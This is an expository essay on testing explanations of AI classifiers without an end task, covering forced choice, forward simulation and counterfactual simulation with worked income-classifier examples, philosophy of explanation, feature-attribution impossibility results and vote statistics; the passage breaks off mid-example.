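# Testing explanations of AI models without an end task: forced choice, forward simulation and counterfactual simulation

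## The three tests and where they come from

An explanation of an AI model is an account, in terms a person can understand, of how the model works or why it produced a particular output. People ask for explanations because the reasons for a modern model's output lie in a list of numbers too long to read. Usually a separate procedure produces the explanation after the target model (the model being explained) has finished training. The procedure works by simplifying, which it can do badly. Different procedures can also contradict one another, and *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who cannot tell which to adopt. An explanation is a claim about the target model, so it needs to be tested.

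The most direct way to test an explanation is to give it to the people who need it and see whether they do their job better. That job, such as a radiologist catching a model's mistakes, is the end task. Often this test isn't possible. Researchers who invent a general method for explaining classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) may not know whether a bank or a hospital will use it. Even if they know a hospital will, they may be unable to recruit enough radiologists.

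In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) set out ways to test explanations without an end task. They first asked when people need an explanation. A machine that sorts letters by postal code doesn't need one, because its errors do little harm or because long use has shown that it works. They argued that the need arises from "incompleteness" in how people have specified a problem. For example, a hospital may optimise a system for cholesterol control without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. A bank may want a fair loan classifier but be unable to write down everything it means by fair. An accuracy score doesn't measure what the designers left out, so a person has to judge the model's reasons.

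Explanations with that purpose have to work on people, but much of the research of the time never checked whether they did. Researchers would declare a family of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then look for the best model in it. Doshi-Velez and Kim summed up this standard as "you'll know it when you see it". They thought it was reasonable up to a point, but it gave no way to compare, for example, a model that uses few features with one that relies on few stored examples.

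### Three levels of evaluation

Their proposal sorted evaluations by who takes part and what the participants do.

The top level is application-grounded evaluation, in which the intended users carry out the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the system's help, and the experimenter assesses the diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by humans help other people with the same task. These experiments give strong evidence but take a lot of time.

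Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a formal property, such as the number of features an explanation mentions, as a proxy for quality. It needs few resources and suits immature methods or cases where an experiment on people would be unethical. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the property matters.

Human-grounded evaluation lies between the two. Real people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The participants can be laypeople, which makes the pool larger and the bill smaller. The level also suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure, where the experimenter wants to control how hard the task is. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested three experiments for the case where there is no specific end goal:

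- Forced choice: people see pairs of explanations and must choose the one they find of higher quality.
- Forward simulation: people receive an explanation and an input, and must correctly simulate the model's output, whatever the true answer is.
- Counterfactual simulation: people receive an explanation, an input and an output, and say what must change for the model to give a different, desired output.

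Ideally, they wrote, the result should depend only on the quality of the explanation. It should not matter whether the explained prediction was correct, or whether the explanation is the model itself (a rule list short enough to read whole) or a later account of an opaque model. They counted the intrusion test, an older experiment on topic models, which group words into themes, as a form of forward simulation. A participant compares the model's true output with a corrupted version and has to find the difference, which is hard without understanding the model's output.

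Doshi-Velez and Kim described each test in a sentence and left sample sizes, scoring rules and controls to whoever ran the experiments. They also left open which features a simplified task must keep for its results to apply to the real one.

### One prediction through all three tests

A common example in this literature is a classifier that predicts from a person's record (age, education, marital status, weekly hours and so on) whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both simulation tests on such a classifier in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Suppose the record describes a 34-year-old man who left education after high school, has never married and works 40 hours a week, and the classifier predicts that he earns at most $50,000.

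One explanation of this output is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. LIME, a popular method of this kind, generates many altered versions of the record, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The participant sees the sum. Say it starts from a baseline of 0.65, takes off 0.35 for never having married, 0.10 for the high-school education and 0.05 for the 40-hour week, and adds 0.05 for age. That leaves an estimated probability of 0.20 that the man earns more than $50,000. (The man and the weights are fictional.)

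The rival explanation is a rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, explained a prediction by a classifier of this sort with a single condition: if a person's education goes no further than high school, the classifier almost always predicts at most $50,000, regardless of the rest of the record. Their method, Anchor, looks for a set of conditions A that is enough to hold the output in place. Formally, if x is the original input, f the classifier and z an altered input that still meets A, the method requires

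P( f(z) = f(x) | z meets A ) ≥ τ.

In the fuller version of the method, *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) sets τ at 0.95 and selects the passing rule that applies to the most inputs.

In a forced choice, the participant sees the record, the output and both explanations side by side, and picks one of the explanations. If 60 of 100 participants pick the rule, it scores 60%, where 50% would mean no preference. No answer is wrong, and the score does not depend on the classifier's behaviour. A participant who already believes that schooling decides income may pick the rule for that reason alone.

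In forward simulation, the participant predicts whether the classifier will output "more than $50,000" or "at most $50,000". The prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's output, even if the classifier is wrong about the person. Taken literally, the 2017 wording pairs each record with its own explanation, which would give away the answer here because the rule above ends with it. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal explained one set of records and tested people on another.

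The two explanations can lead to different predictions on a new record. For a married woman with a high-school education who works 50 hours a week, a participant who has the rule predicts "at most $50,000". A participant who has the weights drops the deductions for never having married and for the 40-hour week, leaves out the amount added for the man's age, gets 0.55 and predicts "more than $50,000". Running the classifier shows which prediction is right. If the woman had a master's degree, the rule would not apply and the participant who has it would have to guess. The other participant could still add up the weights, but LIME fitted them around the man's record and doesn't indicate how far from that record they hold.

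The plain score is the share of correct answers. People can often guess a model's output without help, so the more informative score is the simulatability gain, which is the accuracy with the explanation minus the accuracy without it. Someone who gets 14 of 20 records right unaided and 17 right with explanations has a gain of 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15.

In counterfactual simulation, the participant returns to the 34-year-old man and has to change his record so that the classifier predicts more than $50,000. A participant using the weights would change his marital status, because removing that deduction raises the sum to 0.55, whereas removing the deduction for education raises it only to 0.30. A participant using the rule would expect marriage, or any other edit that leaves his education unchanged, to almost certainly fail, though the rule doesn't guarantee that a degree would be enough. The experimenter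 runs the edited record through the classifier and marks the answer correct if the output flips. Hase and Bansal instead made the edit themselves and asked people for the new output, because that is easier to do at scale.

One record is not enough to rank two methods. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a man to whom the classifier gave a 0.57 probability of a high income, so close to the boundary that almost any change to his record altered the prediction. The rule for him needed conditions on nine of the twelve items in his record, so a participant could learn almost nothing from it about anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented the method, concede that LIME may be the better choice for cases like his.

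### Other kinds of explanation

SHAP, another feature attribution method, uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. SHAP credits each feature with its average contribution across combinations of the other features. An exact calculation with T features would need on the order of 2^T fitted models (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*), so practical versions approximate it. For images, attributions usually take the form of a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that counted most.

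The prototype model that Hase and Bansal built gives a new input the same label as the most similar case it has stored. The participant sees that case and the features that mattered most to the match. For the man's income bracket, the explanation would include a similar person from the stored cases.

A language model can also write out its reasons in sentences, which is called a self-explanation. Sentences can express abstract ideas that a list of weights cannot, and people find them easy to follow. Madsen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more abstract forms of explanation are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less.

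### Plausibility, faithfulness and simulatability

That trade-off involves two easily confused properties. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, and faithfulness is how well it matches what actually produced the model's output. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes et al., 2022) collects the reasons for distinguishing them. An explanation that looks absurd may be a bad explanation, or it may be a faithful explanation of a model that learned something absurd, and inspection cannot tell the two cases apart. A reader can also be convinced by an unfaithful explanation. Some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no connection with the classifier, so a viewer who sees the outline of the right object may mistake it for the classifier's reasoning.

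Simulatability is how well an observer can predict the target model's outputs. Madsen and colleagues cite Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) for the term, an early attempt to sort out what researchers meant by interpretability. They also equate human-grounded evaluation with simulatability and functionally-grounded evaluation with faithfulness. This is simpler than the original scheme, in which the levels describe kinds of experiment rather than properties of explanations, but it doesn't fit forced choice, which is human-grounded and measures plausibility. The two simulation tests do measure simulatability, but none of the three tests measures faithfulness directly.

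### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the lowest figure, 0.7%, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, of which only 253 contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read those 253 and counted 128 that had tested an explanation method on people. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so it would miss a paper that reported its user study only in the body, which makes 0.7% a minimum. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%.

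Surveys that examined the contents of papers found more user studies. Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, while 33% gave only selected examples that looked sensible. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved domain experts, so application-grounded evaluation appeared in roughly one paper in twenty. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 papers from the three main machine learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. On a sample of 25 answers, the model agreed with the researchers 88% of the time. User studies appeared in 11% of the papers, and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. The two surveys selected papers differently, so the drop from 22% to 11% is weak evidence of a decline. A fair estimate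 is that between a tenth and a fifth of papers at leading venues include a user study of some kind, and only some of those studies use one of the three tests.

Studies with human participants are far more common in neighbouring fields. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) reports that 74.1% of the papers at the main visualization conference in 2024 and 2025 involved human participants.

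The usual reason for this gap between advice and practice is that tests with people take time and money. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) acknowledges that researchers often treat human judgement as the gold standard, but sets it aside as too slow for automated research. The advice has hardly changed since 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, still recommends showing people explanations, asking them to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs and comparing their accuracy with a baseline without explanations.

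Many of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues reviewed only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no. Others offered a forced choice between the new method and an alternative with grammatical errors or obvious flaws in its logic. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part.

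## What each test assumes about explanation and understanding

### Forced choice and what readers can see

A forced choice measures the quality of an explanation only if people can recognise a good explanation by reading it. Doshi-Velez and Kim made only a modest claim for the test, calling it a "basic face-validity test made quantitative". A measure has face validity if it looks sensible on the surface.

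Reading an explanation is not enough to judge whether it is faithful to the model. Suppose two classifiers both predict that the 34-year-old man from the earlier example earns at most $50,000. Classifier A relies on his marital status and ignores his education, while classifier B does the reverse. A participant sees the man's record, the prediction and two explanations, one citing marital status and the other citing education. The first explanation is true only of A and the second only of B, but the participant sees the same material whichever classifier made the prediction.

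The participant sees the same screen whichever classifier made the prediction, so they have the same grounds for choosing in both cases. Someone who picks education is right about B and wrong about A, which is no better than random guessing would do on average. Adding participants would not help, because they would all lack the same information. To tell A from B, they would need to see how the classifier treats other records.

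Participants can judge only by their prior beliefs and the wording, so a method could win by writing the most agreeable reason without ever using the classifier.

Classifiers learn from real data, so the reason people expect will often be the true one, which makes plausibility weak evidence of faithfulness. But people often want explanations in order to find models that have learned something absurd, and for those models a forced choice favours the false explanation, because it is the one people expect.

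Psychologists have studied what else sways such choices. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students for the most satisfying explanation of an alien's two symptoms. The alien had either one disease that causes both or two diseases that each cause one. When the students knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

That could be sound reasoning, since having two illnesses at once is usually rarer than having one. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore told 144 participants how many aliens in a population of 750 had each disease. In one version, 50 aliens had the single disease, and 250 and 220 had the other two. If the diseases strike independently, about 73 aliens (250 × 220 / 750) have both of the others, so the two-disease explanation is about 1.5 times as likely. Even so, 61% chose the single disease. When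 the pair was ten times as likely, 39% still did. Lombrozo found that participants, as a group, weighed the frequencies about correctly but started out believing that the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the complex one.

The preference also affected what people remembered. In a third experiment, 108 participants watched individual cases and later estimated how common each disease was. In the version where the single disease was half as likely as the pair, about 7% of the aliens had the single disease. Participants who had chosen it as the explanation estimated 19% on average, and the others estimated 8%.

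Lombrozo then tried two remedies on the version where 61% had chosen the single disease. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one lowered the share to 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling participants how many aliens had both of the other diseases lowered it to 17%. This suggests that in a forced choice between explanations of a model, asking "which is more accurate?" instead of "which is better?" would make little difference unless participants also get evidence about the model.

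An experimenter can't simply correct for a preference for simplicity, because other studies have found the opposite preference. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites findings that people prefer longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that add an empty label for the phenomenon. In the first study of *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, which had 322 participants, longer explanations were also more satisfying.

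Irrelevant detail can also make people prefer an explanation. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* describes the design of the best-known demonstration, a 2008 study by Deena Weisberg and colleagues. Participants, including 81 novices, rated explanations of psychological phenomena. The good explanations gave a mechanism, and the bad ones restated the finding. Each kind came with or without neuroscience that added nothing to the reasoning. People without advanced training preferred the versions with neuroscience.

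Another series of studies by Weisberg and colleagues included a direct choice between a good explanation and a bad one. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, participants generally picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Any reference to the brain was enough to produce the effect, even without jargon. *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* describes an experiment in which adding brain images to the text did not increase the effect. Mentioning a classifier's technical parts might give an explanation the same advantage, though none of these studies tested that.

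A third line of research concerns the feeling of having understood. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil used in 2002. Participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell sharply. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* (Ylikoski, 2009) adds that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

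Psychologists usually attribute this fall in people's ratings of their own understanding to gaps in their knowledge that they notice when writing an explanation. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three studies in which people who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, then reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. A lower rating may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence as well as the discovery of a particular gap.

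The experiments asked people about their own knowledge of everyday devices, so they are only indirect evidence about forced choice. But one of the causes Keil proposed applies closely. People may mistake what they can work out by looking at an object for something they already know. A participant with a clear explanation on the screen could make the same mistake, and a forced choice ends before they have to use the explanation for anything.

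Defenders of forced choice can reply that clarity and relevance matter too, and that readers judge both well. A faithful explanation is useless if nobody can follow it, and asking readers is a more direct way to measure how easy it is to follow than any formula. The experiments above partly support this reply, since participants usually noticed when an explanation was circular, and most of Lombrozo's participants abandoned the simple diagnosis once they saw the relevant number. But the neuroscience results suggest that readers are poor judges of relevance, because they counted irrelevant material as a merit. Forced choice is therefore most useful when the experimenter has already established by other means that both explanations are faithful and wants to know which one people find easier to read.

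### Forward simulation and the link between explaining and predicting

In forward simulation, the participant has to use the explanation to predict the target model's output, and the prediction is checked against what the model actually produces. The test assumes that a person who can predict a model understands it. Philosophers of science have argued over that assumption since the 1940s.

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the classic defence of the view that explanation and prediction have the same structure. On their account, an explanation is a logical argument whose premises are general laws and a statement of the particular circumstances, and whose conclusion describes the event. For example, a sealed pipe burst overnight because water expands when it freezes, the pipe was full of water and the temperature fell below zero. Someone who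 had known those premises the evening before could have predicted the burst. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction differ only in whether the event is already known when someone gives the argument.

A feature attribution fits this pattern fairly well. The weights serve as the law, the person's record supplies the circumstances, and the output follows by addition. On this view, forward simulation is the natural test because it gives someone the premises and checks whether they reach the conclusion.

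The standard counterexample is the barometer. A storm usually follows a sharp drop in its reading, so the drop is a good basis for predicting the storm, but it doesn't explain it. A fall in air pressure causes both the drop in the reading and the storm, and forcing the needle down by hand wouldn't change the weather.

The same thing can happen with a classifier. Suppose an income classifier relies on marital status and ignores each person's role in the household, which the records also list. Almost everyone listed as a husband is married. Participants given an explanation that cites "husband" could therefore predict the output on nearly every ordinary record, and would score almost as high as with the true explanation. They would fail only on records where the two entries don't match.

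The usual reply is that prediction is necessary for understanding, even if it isn't sufficient. On this view, a low score shows that something is wrong with the explanation, though an explanation with a high score may also be wrong. Forward simulation would then be a useful filter, since many explanations might fail it.

Michael Scriven, a philosopher who criticised Hempel's account in the 1950s, argued that prediction isn't necessary either. His example was paresis, a disease of the nervous system that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Syphilis explains why a patient has paresis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knows only that a patient has syphilis should predict that the patient won't develop it. Hempel replied that syphilis is only part of the explanation, and that a complete one would include whatever distinguishes the patients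 who develop paresis from those who don't.

Hempel's reply is easier to accept for a classifier than for a disease. An ordinary trained classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so a complete account of it would permit perfect prediction. The explanations people test are far from complete. An explanation of one output may be correct about that output but be little help in predicting the output for the next record, as with the rule that needed nine conditions to cover a single man. A low score on new records then shows that the explanation doesn't generalise, which is a fault only if someone claimed it would.

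A participant can also score low because they couldn't use a correct explanation. Forward simulation tests the explanation and its reader together. This is an advantage when a method is meant to help people, since it has to produce explanations they can use, but a drawback when the goal is to find out whether the method describes the model correctly.

Ylikoski offers a more moderate case for the test. Following Wittgenstein, he treats understanding as an ability rather than a feeling or a state of mind, and he describes the feeling of understanding as a fallible sign of that ability. People can show that they understand a thing by controlling it, anticipating what it will do, or explaining it to others. They understand it better when their predictions are more precise and hold in a wider range of circumstances. But Ylikoski counts prediction as only one criterion, since a person may predict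 well without being able to state the principle behind the predictions.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts this view and reports such a case. Its 200 participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI whose rule the researchers had set. Some predicted accurately but then described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Their prediction scores can't show whether they had picked up the right rule without being able to put it into words, or had relied on a different pattern that happened to give the same answers.

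### Counterfactual simulation and Woodward's account

The barometer fails as an explanation because moving its needle would not change the weather. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, built a general theory on this kind of observation in *Making Things Happen* (2003). For Woodward, an explanation has to answer "what if things had been different?" questions by citing a factor and indicating how the outcome would change if someone intervened on it. An intervention, in this sense, changes the factor without affecting the outcome by any other route. Lowering the air pressure would count as an intervention, but waiting for a day with lower pressure would not, because such a day may differ in other ways.

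Counterfactual simulation applies this idea to a target model. Participants who believe that the income classifier relies on "husband" will edit the household role, see the prediction stay the same and lose the point. Those who know that it relies on marital status will edit that instead. Two explanations that scored almost equally in forward simulation therefore get different scores in this test. Woodward's account also suggests a way to grade explanations, which Ylikoski adopts. A person's understanding is deeper the more "what if" questions they can answer and the more varied those questions are.

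Models suit this theory unusually well because an experimenter can easily find the correct answer to each "what if" question by changing one entry in a record, leaving everything else as it was and running the classifier again. By contrast, meteorologists can't test a theory of storms in this way, because they can't lower the air pressure over a city.

The answers concern only the model. If changing "never married" to "married" raises the predicted income, the classifier depends on that entry. A participant may confuse this with whether getting married would raise a person's actual income, which is a separate question. Some edits also produce records that no real person could have, such as a husband who has never married. The classifier will still return an output for such a record, but its behaviour there may matter little to its users.

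On Woodward's account, someone can also pass the test without knowing how the model works. Two models can give the same output for every possible input but calculate it in different ways. Every question about changed inputs has the same answer for both, so counterfactual simulation can't show which calculation took place. It can test an explanation's claims about which inputs matter and how, but testing claims about the steps in between would require intervening inside the model.

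### When feature attributions cannot answer "what if" questions

If a good explanation answers "what if" questions, it matters which kinds of explanation contain the answers. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two of the most popular feature attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, in general do not. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

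Both methods compare the output for an input x with the model's behaviour on a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image. Both also have two properties that their users count as strengths. The first is completeness. If f is the model and Φ₁ to Φₚ are the attributions of its p features, then

Φ₁ + … + Φₚ = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline).

The other property is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

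The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves a little way from its present value. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, and must choose between them from the attributions alone. Bilodeau and colleagues score the user on the worst case. Specificity is the lowest chance of a correct answer over all the models in which the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. They prove that for every complete and linear method, and for every way of reading its attributions,

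specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss already reaches the limit, with 0.5 for each, and so does always answering "rises", with 1 and 0.

An invented example shows why. A model estimates the probability that a person has a high income from weekly hours alone, and the person works 40 hours. The baseline is two people, one working 20 hours and the other 60. In the table, model A's estimate rises around 40 hours and model B's falls.

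| Weekly hours | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 35 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 45 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both models output 0.4 for this person, and both average 0.2 over the baseline. Completeness therefore requires the attribution for hours to be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in both. A user who sees +0.2 and advises working more hours is right about A and wrong about B. As in the argument against forced choice, the user sees the same evidence in both cases, but the correct answer differs.

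The general proof works the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near x and any attribution value, some model has both. They change the model's curve far from x, which shifts the baseline average and therefore the attribution, but leave the curve near x unchanged. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because if a model depends only on hours, the attribution for hours must be the same however many other features there are.

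The proof requires some of the baseline to lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and a single training example outside that range is enough. It also requires the family of possible models to be rich enough to contain curves that bend in this way, as neural networks of moderate size are. The proof covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. It does not cover yes-or-no entries in a record.

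Researchers do draw the inferences that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. In general, one can't infer from a zero attribution that the output is insensitive to the feature, or from a positive one that increasing the feature would increase the output.

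A worst-case theorem leaves open whether SHAP fails on the models people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical cases. For a family of very simple curves with random coefficients, they proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used attributions to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

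The theorem doesn't apply in several cases. If the model is linear, the attributions recover its behaviour exactly. If the user asks only about extremely small changes, the gradient (the slope of the output at x) gives the right answer because it doesn't depend on a baseline. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, because LIME approximates the model near x. In the experiments on tabular data, LIME and the gradient sometimes did much better than chance, but not reliably. On images, every method was close to chance.

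Attributions that score whole groups of features may also avoid this problem. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for group attributions.

The theorem also assumes that the user has only the attributions. Participants in a counterfactual simulation usually also see the input and the output, and have their own beliefs about what affects income. They can therefore beat chance even when a SHAP explanation contributed nothing, so only the simulatability gain would show whether it helped.

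The last option is to query the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, a user can try n random values of it and check whether the output changes. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By the formula that Bilodeau and colleagues derive, this procedure never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 92% after five tries. For ten features at once, comparable reliability takes about 20,000 tries, because the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

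Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the end task first and then look for the most direct way to do it, which may not involve an explanation. This conclusion challenges any test without an end task. But direct queries answer only the questions a user thinks to ask, and someone who doesn't know that a watermark on an X-ray could matter won't think to vary it.

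## Forced choice: asking people which explanation is better

A forced-choice study measures plausibility, and it needs little more than model outputs with explanations and people to read them. Most of the design work is making sure people vote on the explanations and not on something else on the screen.

### Running the test

The experimenter chooses a set of inputs, ideally at random, runs the target model on them and applies two explanation methods to each output. Each question then shows one input, one output and the two explanations. If each explanation came with a different output, people could vote for the output they agreed with and ignore the explanations.

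Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) met a version of this problem in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, when they tested written explanations of answers to common-sense questions. In pilot studies, they found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it supported, so they told participants to treat the given answer as correct and hid the alternative answers.

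Keeping the output the same is harder when each explanation comes from a different model. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) compared heatmaps from two image classifiers, using only images that both had labelled correctly. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) compared three concept bottleneck models, which first score an image for named concepts and then predict its class from those scores. It included images that some of the models got wrong, and participants saw the true class next to each prediction. On those images, participants could simply vote for a model that was right.

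Some people favour whatever is on the left, so experimenters assign the explanations to sides at random. They can also correct for this preference statistically. *DSArena* (2026), which turns users' choices between AI-written data analyses into a leaderboard, estimates the effect of position from the votes and controls for it.

The wording of the question decides what the votes measure. Votes on "Which is clearer?" measure how easy an explanation is to read, and votes on "Which is more convincing?" measure how well it persuades. "Which better shows why the model gave this output?" is a question about the model, whose workings participants can't see. *Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) asked 13 people which of two heatmaps best described the object in a picture, and reported the votes as a measure of trust in the classifier. A heatmap that covers the object could win such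 a vote even if the classifier relied on the background.

Doshi-Velez and Kim described a test in which people have to pick one explanation, but many later studies let them call a tie. How the experimenter counts ties can change the reported result. In the *Grad-CAM++* study, the new method got 44% of the votes on 250 images, the older Grad-CAM got 22%, and 34% went to "same". Dropping the ties raises the new method's share to 66%, while splitting them evenly raises it to 61%. Readers need the number of ties to interpret any of these figures.

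Finally, the experimenter has to catch people who click without looking. *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), a study of page layouts, adds one pair with an empty candidate to every ten real pairs, and anyone who picks the empty one isn't paying attention. Wiegreffe and colleagues also used a riskier filter, replacing the votes of participants whose removal substantially raised the agreement among the others. That catches careless people, but it also removes people with unusual tastes, so the remaining votes overstate how much readers agree.

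### Why a choice and not a rating

Forced choice asks people only which of two explanations is better, so it avoids the inconsistency of rating scales. When people rate each explanation from 1 to 7, one person's 5 can be another person's 3, and the same person may become stricter after seeing a few good explanations. Karadag and colleagues used pairs because they doubted that people could use a numerical scale consistently across birds, household objects and landscapes. For the same reason, *ShapBPT* (2026) has participants rank four heatmaps side by side.

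Ratings on several scales also contain less information than they appear to. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025) had 206 people rate 30 counterfactual explanations on eight scales, including feasibility, completeness and trust. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have led to a different output. Ratings on almost all the scales rose and fell together. Domnich and colleagues concluded that people probably judge an explanation as a whole and that this judgement affects every rating they give.

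A forced choice shows which explanation people prefer, but the preferred one may still be bad. In one comparison by Wiegreffe and colleagues, people preferred explanations by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to human-written ones by 79% to 7%. The human-written explanations were often ungrammatical, so this preference was weak evidence that GPT-3's were good. When the researchers asked whether GPT-3's explanations for the same kind of question were acceptable, all three raters said yes for only 46% of them.

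People sometimes choose an explanation only because they dislike the other one. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, showed participants two ways to get a rejected loan approved. Some said they had picked one only because the other required an implausibly large change. An "equally bad" button gives some information about whether people find either explanation good, and a yes-or-no question about each explanation gives more.

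### From votes to a ranking

Suppose 100 people compare the rule and the weights from the income example, and 62 of them pick the rule. If people had no preference, each vote would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would have probability p ≈ 0.02. The 95% interval for the true share who prefer the rule runs from about 52% to 71%, so there probably is a preference, but it may be tiny. With 60 votes instead of 62, p would be 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Small preferences take many votes to detect; if the true share is 55%, a study needs about 780 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

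These figures assume independent votes. If the same people vote repeatedly, their votes resemble one another, and n votes are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where m is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. Ten people who cast ten votes each, with ρ = 0.2, provide the equivalent of 36 votes. The interval around 62% then widens to between 46% and 76%, and the preference could be due to chance. The *Grad-CAM++* study collected 3,250 votes, but they came from 13 people. The same problem arises with inputs. The 20 students in *ShapBPT* all judged the same four pictures, which is too few to show how the method does on pictures in general.

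To rank more than two methods, researchers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each method i gets a strength aᵢ, and the model assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(aᵢ) + exp(aⱼ)).

Only the differences between strengths matter, so one method's strength can be set to 0. Suppose the third method in the income example shows participants a similar person from the training data, and the weights beat it in 70% of votes. If the similar case has strength 0, the weights have strength ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. The rule beats the weights in 62% of votes, so its strength is higher by ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49, which makes it 1.34. The model then predicts that the rule would beat the similar case in 79% of votes, even if nobody has compared the two.

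With real data, a program looks for the strengths that make the full set of observed votes most probable. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (2025) counts a tie as half a win for each side. To correct for a preference for the left, the program can add a constant to the strength of the left-hand explanation in each comparison and estimate that constant too.

Comparing k methods with each other takes k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or 3 pairs for three methods, 15 for six and 45 for ten. At 100 votes per pair, ten methods need 4,500 votes. More pairs also mean more chances of a false alarm. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), which compares three kinds of chatbot apology, divides its significance threshold of 0.05 by three because it tests three pairs. With 15 pairs the threshold would be 0.003, and 62 votes out of 100 would no longer pass.

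An experimenter can fit the Bradley-Terry model with fewer pairs, as long as the comparisons link all the methods directly or indirectly. Nine pairs are enough for ten methods, but with only nine the experimenter can't check whether a single scale fits the votes.

Sometimes a single scale doesn't fit. Suppose three readers rank the explanations as follows:

- Reader 1: rule, weights, similar case
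- Reader 2: weights, similar case, rule
- Reader 3: similar case, rule, weights

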